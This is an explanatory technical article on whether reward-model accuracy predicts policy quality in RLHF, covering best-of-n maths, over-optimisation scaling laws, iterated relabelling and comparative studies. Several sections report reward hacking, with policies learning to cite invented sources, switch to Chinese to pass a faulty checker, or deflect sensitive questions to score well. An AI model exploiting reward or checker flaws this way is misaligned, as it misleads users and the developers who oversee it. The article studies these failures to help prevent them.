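Plot many pairs of responses with the quality difference on one axis and the independent error on the other. The points form a round cloud in which every direction is equally likely. The reward model ranks a pair wrongly when its point falls in one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(ρ). The share of correct rankings is therefore

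accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

An accuracy of 70 percent corresponds to wedges of 54 degrees and a correlation of 0.59.

If the reward model picks the best of 16 responses, and the scores are independent and normal, the chosen response's score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Its expected quality is ρ times that, or 1.04 standard deviations above the mean.

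| Accuracy against the true ranking (%) | Correlation | Quality gained by best-of-16 (standard deviations) | Chance that the chosen response is better than a single new one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 65 |
| 70 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 78 |
| 75.9 | 0.73 | 1.28 | 84 |
| 83.3 | 0.87 | 1.53 | 90 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 94 |

At 70 percent accuracy, best-of-16 gains about as much as a perfect reward model would gain from best-of-4. A developer can make up for the weaker reward model by drawing more samples, but would need about 450 to match the gain of 1.77 that a perfect model gets from 16.

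An accuracy of 70 percent is better than it sounds, partly because the errors are concentrated in pairs of similar quality. In this model, the average quality difference in misranked pairs is about 60 percent of that in correctly ranked pairs.

The table also assumes a test against the true ranking, but published accuracies come from tests against individual choices, which are noisy. For InstructGPT's labels, this noise may limit measured accuracy to about 80 percent. With that ceiling, a measured 70 percent corresponds to 75.9 percent against the true ranking if people go against the general preference mostly on close pairs, and to 83.3 percent if they flip 20 percent of the labels at random. A reward model that matches 70 percent of human choices could gain anywhere from 1.04 to 1.53 standard deviations, depending on why people disagree.

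### Errors that follow a pattern

All these figures assume that the reward model's errors have no pattern. A reward model is a fixed function of the text, so it makes the same error each time it scores the same response, and sampling more responses doesn't average that error away. If the errors are unrelated to anything a policy can control, the policy can't learn to exploit them. But if the reward model overrates a recognisable kind of response, training makes that kind more common.

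In this example, half of a policy's responses are sound and half are flawed, and 30 percent of the flawed ones cite an invented source. Of two reward models that score these responses, the first makes a separate random error on each, just large enough that a sound response outscores a flawed one 70 percent of the time. The second always ranks sound responses above ordinary flawed ones, but ranks any response with an invented source above both. Both models are 70 percent accurate on pairs of one sound and one flawed response. The table shows, for each model, how often its highest-scoring response is sound.

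| Responses to choose from | Random errors: chosen response is sound (%) | Overrates invented sources: chosen response is sound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 68 | 51 |
| 16 | 79 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 0 |

The reward models do equally well at choosing the better of two responses, because that is what an accuracy test measures. With more responses, equal accuracy does not guarantee equal performance. The first reward model's choices keep improving as the number of responses grows, but the second's soon become worse than random, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an invented source.

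Reinforcement learning would have a similar effect on the policy itself, and a KL penalty might not prevent it. At the start, 15 percent of the policy's responses contain invented sources. Raising that to 100 percent while changing nothing else would produce a KL divergence of log(1/0.15), or about 1.9. At Anthropic's coefficient of 0.001, the penalty would be about 0.002 points, which is negligible next to any noticeable gain in score.

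Bai and colleagues found that many of their earlier policies had learned such a pattern, giving the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers trace this partly to their labels. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the reward model learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. A policy could therefore score well just by refusing or deflecting.

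*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model will learn any shift in raters' judgement that consistently favours the same kind of wording. Suppose rested raters split evenly between two responses, but 60 percent of tired raters choose the more confident one. A reward model that fits the tired raters' choices exactly will score the confident response log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. More labels from tired raters would only make this estimate more precise. The paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how large such shifts are in practice.

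### Which errors do the most damage

Random errors also harm training. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) analyses training in which each response is either right or wrong and the reward is sometimes flipped at random. If the flip rate is 30 percent, a right answer earns an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3. Right answers still earn more, but the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.4. The paper proves that such noise weakens the learning signal and can leave the policy at a worse end point, so longer training doesn't fully make up for it.

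But *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that errors that depend on the policy's own behaviour do much more harm than independent errors. It studied models that supply their own rewards on questions with known answers, and varied the kind of error while keeping the overall rate the same. Rewarding wrong answers also did much more harm than failing to reward right ones, though an accuracy test counts both errors equally. Correcting every missed reward gave the policy a final accuracy of 74.8 percent, lower than correcting only some of the undeserved rewards.

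Not every patterned error matters, either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) is a mathematical analysis of policy gradient, the family of algorithms that most RLHF projects use. It finds that errors in scoring a response have almost no effect on training if the starting policy hardly ever writes that response, or if the response still gets a low score. Some errors help, because a policy can get stuck for a long time on mediocre responses that earn a moderate reward, and a reward model that scores them too low steers the policy away from them.

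*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, describes systematic checker errors, some of which policies exploited. In one experiment, faulty tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the reward, but the policy didn't write more of those programs over 800 training steps, and its accuracy on new problems stayed the same. In another, a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

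The same review reports that LLM judges that were at most 81 percent accurate left a policy worse than it had been at the start, while those that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. This doesn't contradict the results for InstructGPT, because the judges were scored against an answer key, so every disagreement was the judge's error. Many disagreements with human choices are not errors by the reward model. The result does suggest that 70 percent accuracy would be far too low for checkable answers.

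### Over-optimisation as people judged it

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model before people liked its summaries less. They trained several policies with KL penalties of different strengths, all against the same reward model, which was an earlier version of those in their main results. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones written by Reddit users.

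The summaries improved when a strong penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. As the researchers weakened the penalty, people's preference for the summaries levelled off and then declined, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences. The reward model hadn't changed, so it was as accurate as before on the kind of summaries it had trained on, but the policy no longer wrote summaries of that kind.

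ROUGE, a weaker measure than the reward models, scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary. It agreed with labellers about 57 percent of the time on summaries from models trained without reinforcement learning. When the researchers used ROUGE to pick the best of n summaries, quality peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level than with their reward models. On summaries from policies trained on human feedback, ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell to about 50 percent, the level expected by chance.

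Collecting new human judgements for every policy is slow, so Bai and colleagues also tried a faster test. They split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first model and used the second to check the results, much as a test set is used to detect overfitting. The two reward models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave the policies higher scores than the second did, which suggests that the policies were exploiting errors specific to the first.

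The check misses any error that both reward models share, and two models trained on choices from the same crowdworkers probably share many. If both overrated answers that cite invented sources, their scores would rise together. When Anthropic's crowdworkers judged a later series of policies at several points in training, they found large improvements that did not match the reward models' predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of this mismatch to changes in the kind of text the policies wrote.

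### A formula for the rise and fall

Measuring over-optimisation precisely takes far more human judgements than researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with one of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward models. They treated its scores as the true quality, or "gold" reward, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised policies against those models, and measured the gold reward during optimisation.

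They measured how far each policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. The gold reward, counted from zero at the start, followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α determines how quickly quality rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

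The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly. If quality peaked at n = 100, then by the formula it would fall back to its starting level at around n = 5 million, far more samples than anyone would normally draw. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because its KL divergence keeps growing as training continues.

One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a very small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, its top response was a muddled description of a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge but which had a lower gold reward. Among 30,000, its top response was about potholes and had a slightly higher gold reward than the sponge. The gold reward model makes mistakes too, and Gao and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't capture the gap between labels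 and what people want.

The labels contained no noise, because the response with the higher gold reward was always marked as preferred. A perfect reward model could have scored 100 percent on them. Over-optimisation still occurred, so human disagreement can't have caused it, and removing that disagreement from real labels wouldn't be enough to prevent over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues also considered whether random errors could explain the decline. If gold reward and error are independent and normal, as in the best-of-16 calculation above, the expected gold reward rises by a fixed fraction, ρ², of any rise in the score. At a correlation of 0.59, that fraction is 35 percent, so quality would improve more slowly than the score but would never fall. Since the gold reward did fall, they suspect that the main cause was text unlike anything in the training data. For example, a reward model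 might learn that longer answers are better because that was true of every answer it was trained on.

In these experiments, the KL penalty protected against over-optimisation only about as well as stopping training early. At the same KL divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had about the same gold reward as one trained without it, but a higher score from the reward model used in training. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that a larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger one gained less from optimisation.

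The same rise and fall in quality occurs with methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for length during training didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

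### How many comparisons a policy can use

A reward model needs a minimum amount of data before it is any use. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 four times barely lowered the log loss, from 0.686 to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons brought it down to 0.655. (Equal scores for all responses would give 0.693.)

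Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable improvement depends on the number of comparisons, M. They assume that the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of all responses would be relevant to a given prompt. For a policy with a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

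improvement ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit, K, applies even with perfect information about quality. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.84, so it can't gain more than 1.92 standard deviations. With a perfect reward model it gains 1.77, which is close to that limit. The second limit comes from the data, because M comparisons include at most 2M different responses, and we can't use them to identify anything better than the best relevant response among those.

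When K is much larger than log(pM), the policy has moved further than its data can justify and risks over-optimising. A developer can't use the formula to find exactly where to stop, because p is an idealised quantity that nobody can measure directly. The formula does show that more data helps slowly, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √(log M) by only 40 percent.

To test this growth rate, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its choices. They measured the best improvement each smaller model could achieve by picking from up to 8,192 responses. A curve based on √(log M) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in this improvement, far more than curves based on M or √M did.

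They repeated the test with noisy labels, drawing each label at random with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model instead of always marking the response with the higher gold reward. This made 33.6 percent of the labels disagree with the gold ranking, so even a perfect reward model would have matched only about 66 percent of them, at the low end of the accuracy developers report on human choices. The improvement still grew with more data in much the same way, and the curve explained about 95 to 96 percent of the variation.

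This supports the idea that a low accuracy score need not prevent progress when the labels are noisy. But a good fit describes the curve's shape, not its height, so it doesn't show how much the noise reduced the improvement. The noise was also random by design, so the labels contained no shared mistake, such as favoring invented sources, that more data would have reinforced. And the researchers only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so no policy could drift into unfamiliar text through training.

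### Stopping, checking and collecting new labels

If over-optimisation happens because a policy's responses become unlike those in the reward model's training data, developers can collect new data on the responses it now produces. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week for five weeks. They had crowdworkers compare responses from the latest policies, added these comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model, and used it to train new policies.

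To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, they trained two policies with the same settings and the same number of comparisons. One used about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the original model. The other used about 15,000 of those, plus 15,000 from best-of-n and 15,000 from recent policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the harder comparisons were worth collecting even though they lowered the reward model's measured accuracy.

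Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds, with new labels and a new reward model for each, raises the final gold reward by βd log k. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption.

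Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation decreased each round, but some remained after the fourth, and for most methods the gains became smaller after the third. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting from the original model each round was reliable, but policies that continued from an over-optimised one often failed to recover.

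New labels correct only the errors that labellers notice. If labellers check the sources a policy invents, the next reward model will learn to penalise invented sources, but if the sources impress them, each round of labelling will reinforce the behaviour. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with dead links, which weekly labelling could have reinforced in the same way.

A developer who knows only that a reward model is 70 percent accurate therefore can't predict how much training it will support. Bai and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which developers save copies of the policy during training and have people compare them. If people stop preferring the newer copies while the reward-model score is still rising, the reward model is no longer good enough for that policy. These comparisons can also help train a replacement reward model, and Anthropic added its comparisons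 between models to the training data.

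## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

A reward model with much higher accuracy usually produces a better policy, but a difference of a few points doesn't reliably predict which of two reward models will produce the better one. Accuracy predicts results well for best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters. It predicts them less well for reinforcement learning, where the outcome also depends on how far apart the scores are and how well the reward model suits the policy.

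The direct test is to train a policy against each reward model and compare the policies. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this is expensive and noisy, and that the results may depend on incidental choices such as the algorithm and the amount of compute. Most studies therefore compare only a few reward models, and many use another reward model instead of people to judge the policies.

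### Where accuracy predicted the result

Frick and colleagues had people judge policies trained with nine different reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all the responses. For each reward model, the team paired its top-scoring response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-ranked one. They then trained a copy of the Llama model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies and three unmodified models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes over six days.

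The table shows four of the nine reward models. The Arena scores have margins of error of about 10 points.

| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's votes (%) | Arena score of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 1172 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 1173 |
| None (the starting model) | n/a | 1178 |

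The best policy scored 38 points above the starting model, a lead that corresponds to winning about 55 percent of votes. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error.

Accuracy on human preferences predicted these scores better than any other measure the team tried, with a reported correlation of 0.77. With nine reward models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many measures tends to inflate the reported figure. The test also favoured accuracy on Arena votes, because Arena's visitors judged the policies too. Scores on the original RewardBench, whose labels come from elsewhere, correlated negatively with the results.

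The evidence is stronger for best-of-n. Malik and colleagues had one model write 16 responses to each question from seven benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, code and factual knowledge. They then had each of 113 reward models pick the best response. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its picks. Both the score and the quality of the picks mostly measure whether answers are correct, so the correlation might be lower for matters of taste.

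Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared best-of-n and reinforcement learning using the same reward models. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination they calculated

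share of possible gain = (quality after optimising the substitute − starting quality) / (quality after optimising the true reward − starting quality).

The rank correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This relationship is useful for choosing a reward model, although Wen and colleagues call it weak. Suppose a choice scores 1 point if the chosen model produces the best policy, 1/2 if it produces the second best, 1/3 if the third best, and so on. Always choosing the most accurate of the nine substitutes scored an average of 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for choosing at random.

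Reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies, even though the models shared a starting point and a dataset and differed only in which labels the researchers had flipped.

### Where accuracy failed

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained small language models to write long answers to factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the reward models' accuracy by stopping their training after different numbers of steps. Accuracy ranged from 49 to 69 percent for relevance, 64 to 77 percent for factuality, and 44 to 70 percent for completeness. In all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model below the top of its accuracy range.

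This is weak evidence of a paradox. The team compared many reward models, so the most accurate one could easily fail to produce the best policy by chance. If 20 reward models were equally good, the most accurate would produce the best policy only one time in 20. Stopping training at different points also changes more than accuracy, since longer training can make a reward model overconfident. The policies were also judged by other reward models, not people. These judges were 69.6, 77.8 and 70.9 percent accurate, barely better than the most accurate reward models in the test, so their errors could have determined which policy ranked first.

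Lai and colleagues found a clearer failure of accuracy to predict policy quality. They compared two LLM judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a larger model specially trained to evaluate responses. The two judges scored within 0.6 points of each other on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE. The researchers then used each judge to train a policy from Qwen3-8B with the same settings. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but results differed on a set of benchmarks covering mathematics, science, code and conversation. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

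Their explanation is that RRM-32B often chose the right response for the wrong reason. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and uses a bulleted list, and the other is cold and clinical. A judge that picks the sympathetic response because of its bullet points matches the label, but a policy trained on its verdicts could learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

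To measure this, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each label and check whether the judge's explanation agreed with it. On HelpSteer3, 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct choices had explanations that failed this check, compared with 40 percent of Qwen3-14B's. Counting only correct choices whose explanations passed lowers RRM-32B's score from 74.7 to 30.6 percent and Qwen3-14B's from 74.1 to 44.5 percent.

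Across the trained policies, this stricter score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with average benchmark results, depending on the test set, while ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38. But the published figures are consistent with a calculation from just seven policies, and much of the difference comes from RRM-32B's poor result. Without RRM-32B, the correlation for ordinary accuracy is 0.81 on HelpSteer3, 0.66 on RewardBench 2 and 0.65 on PPE, compared with 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92 for the stricter score. Ordinary accuracy was therefore a reasonable guide to policy performance except in the one case where a judge's reasons were unusually bad, which is the case a developer would most want to detect.

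The stricter score depends heavily on Gemini, which wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges against them. The researchers compared Gemini's checks with human annotators' and considered it reliable, but they acknowledge that a preference can have several valid explanations.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their reward models for PPO. Each policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model fine-tuned on example answers, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Reward models with very low scores on RewardBench 2 produced poor policies, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good ones, with averages around 60. For each reward model, the team reported the best saved copy of the policy over several settings, so the results show what each reward model could achieve with good tuning, but not which ones would have caused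 over-optimisation in a longer run.

Some reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced much worse policies. The largest drop occurred when the reward model and the policy were built from different fine-tuned models. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked poorly for training a policy built from Tulu 3 8B SFT, even though both are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Performance also fell when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts from the one used for PPO. Repeating the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap.

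The same reward models still did well at best-of-n, picking good responses from sets of 16. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Correct rankings that teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains one way an accurate reward model can fail. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the variance of the scores given to the policy's responses, meaning their average squared distance from the mean. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy gets only a weak training signal.

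Suppose that a policy can give three answers to a question. It gives a clear answer 10 percent of the time, a vague one 89.9 percent of the time, and gibberish 0.1 percent of the time. People prefer the clear answer to the vague one, and the vague one to gibberish. In a simple policy with one adjustable number for each answer, training changes that number at a rate of

push = probability of the answer × (its score − the average score).

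The average score weights each answer's score by the answer's probability. The table compares two reward models that both score answers from 0 to 1, and it leaves out the KL penalty.

| Answer | Probability (%) | Score from model 1 | Push from model 1 | Score from model 2 | Push from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10 | 1.00 | +0.0019 | 1.00 | +0.0900 |
| Vague | 89.9 | 0.98 | −0.0009 | 0.00 | −0.0903 |
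| Gibberish | 0.1 | 0.00 | −0.0010 | 0.50 | +0.0004 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Model 2 ranks gibberish above the vague answer, so its accuracy is 67 percent. Yet training with model 2 initially pushes the policy towards the clear answer 47 times as strongly, because model 2 puts a larger gap between the scores of the two answers that the policy usually gives. The variance of the scores is 0.09 under model 2 and 0.001 under model 1. Model 2's mistake does almost no harm at first, since the policy hardly ever writes gibberish.

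A higher learning rate would compensate for model 1's weak training signal in this example, but in practice the same learning rate applies to every prompt, including those with well-separated scores. Best-of-n avoids this problem. With model 1, it would select the clear answer whenever that answer was in the sample, and it would never select gibberish over a vague answer.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time needed to raise quality by a given amount. The limit is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises it tenfold. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with a very inaccurate one. The inaccurate model in that proof gives a high score to one excellent response and misranks most of the rest. This extreme case shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee fast training,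 but real reward models needn't behave like it.

To test the theory, they used the reward model ArmoRM as the true measure of quality. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's choices, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy itself rather than from a public dataset of other models' responses. A sixth was ArmoRM with its scores moved closer together but kept in the same order. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

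| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on the public dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The squeezed version of ArmoRM improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the imperfect reward models produced a better policy than ArmoRM itself, although quality was measured by ArmoRM's scores. With longer training, quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could then fall.

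After one pass, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in quality. Accuracy had a negative correlation with it, −0.28 on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on the public dataset. The negative figures are due in large part to the squeezed model, which the researchers built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that accuracy on other models' responses can rank reward models in almost the reverse order of how much they improve the policy. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94, but the experiment included only six reward models.

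High reward variance isn't enough to produce a better policy either. In another experiment, the team trained several policies against four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four on RewardBench, had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it raised its score the most, but quality didn't rise to match. The best reward model depended on the policy, because a reward model can separate one policy's typical responses well and another's poorly.

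### Counting only the harmful errors

A follow-up by the same group, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sorts a reward model's errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. Giving a bad response a middling score is a less obvious harmful error. If the policy produces that response much more often than an excellent one, training can stall on it, just as it can on responses that really are mediocre.

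The same thing can happen with partial credit. The researchers trained a small model to follow two instructions, such as starting the response with a verb while meeting a second constraint. When one instruction was much easier for the model than the other, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that followed both instructions sometimes taught the model to follow both.

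The paper uses this classification to propose harm-aware accuracy. This measure ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected response scores below the average for the policy's own responses, since training would then tend to make that response less likely anyway. For example, if the preferred response scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the wrong ranking counts when the policy's responses average 0.3 but not when they average 0.6.

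A weakness of this rule is that if a reward model overrated everything the policy wrote, the average would rise and most of the model's errors on other responses would no longer count.

The researchers tested the measure with 13 reward models and four small policies, again using ArmoRM as the true measure of quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policies' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to generate didn't consistently help, although the theory suggests that errors on unlikely responses matter little. Even the best version's correlation with improvement was below 0.4, and some correlations were negative. The paper concludes that reliable evaluation may need more than adjustments to accuracy.

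### Why the studies disagree

The table leaves out Chen and colleagues, who give no correlation.

| Study | Reward models | How they used the scores | Correlation of accuracy with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO on pairs chosen by score | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
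| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Levels off above low scores |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Reinforcement learning | −0.51 to −0.28 |

The training method explains much of the pattern. The three highest correlations come from procedures that use only the order of the scores. Frick and colleagues' experiment is one of these, because DPO used only which response the reward model ranked higher. Squeezing the reward model's scores into a narrower range would have left the pairs unchanged. The responses also all came from the starting model, so the reward model never had to score unfamiliar text from a policy that had drifted. The cleanest evidence is the comparison within Wen and colleagues' study, where changing only the method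 lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.61.

Correlations also shrink when all the reward models have similar accuracy. If accuracy has a correlation of 0.8 with policy quality across a wide range of reward models, the correlation would be about 0.4 in a group with a third of that spread in accuracy, even though the underlying relationship is the same. The judges in Lai and colleagues' comparison scored within a narrow range on HelpSteer3, from 72.9 to 76.3 percent. Similar accuracy can't explain the weak correlations in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, whose reward models covered a wide range of benchmark scores.

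The choice of test pairs matters in a less predictable way. Razin and colleagues' results suggest testing on the policy's own responses, but Wen and colleagues found that this didn't consistently make accuracy a better predictor of policy performance. The quality of the responses mattered more in their study. The most informative pairs for PPO compared a very good response with an average one, while those for best-of-n compared an average response with a poor one. This is likely because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model spends more of the run comparing good responses. The prompts mattered too. For best-of-n on mathematics questions, the results had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics pairs, but only 0.29 with accuracy on chat pairs.

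Finally, researchers don't all mean the same thing by a better policy. In one of Lai and colleagues' experiments, training the 8-billion-parameter judge to match more labels raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7 to 89.2 percent, but the average benchmark score of the policy trained with it fell from 58.1 to 57.6. The policy's average rose from 59.6 to 64.1 on the three benchmarks of general conversation, but fell from 57.2 to 53.7 on the five for mathematics, science, code and precise instructions.

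Such a trade-off can be avoided. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe models that NVIDIA trained with RLHF and then with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They found that the RLHF stage also improved reasoning, partly by making responses less wordy.

### What to report beside accuracy

An accuracy figure is much more useful with an estimate of its ceiling. Developers can get one by having several people independently judge a sample of the test pairs and reporting how often two of them agree.

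Reports should also break accuracy down by difficulty and type of prompt. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the policy's Arena score better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They attribute this to the policy's ability to exploit a weakness in any one area. For reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues' results suggest reporting accuracy on pairs of good and average responses separately. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) adds that benchmark scores alone can hide poor calibration, so reports should also include log loss or a calibration curve.

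The developer has to measure the variance of the scores on responses from the policy they intend to train, by sampling several responses to each training prompt, scoring them on a common scale, and measuring how much the scores differ within each prompt. Training may be slow if the variance is low, but high variance helps only if the reward model is also accurate on those responses, as RM-Gemma-2B's failure shows. The report should name the model that the reward model started from and the source of its training prompts, because a mismatch with the policy can outweigh a large lead in accuracy.

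Best-of-n results are easy to add and can reveal errors that tests on pairs of responses don't. The developer measures the quality of the response the reward model chooses as n grows. If quality levels off or falls while the sample still contains better responses, the reward model is overrating worse ones. Frick and colleagues ran this test with up to 32 responses, and on a programming benchmark many of the reward models began to pick worse answers as n increased. Good best-of-n results don't guarantee good results from reinforcement learning, since Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models did well at best-of-n and badly with PPO.

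Only people's judgements of the trained policy can settle whether it is better in the sense that RLHF intends. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that this check and the training both rely on human approval, so they can fail together. The check is more informative when the judges did not help produce the training data and have the time and knowledge to verify the claims in the responses.
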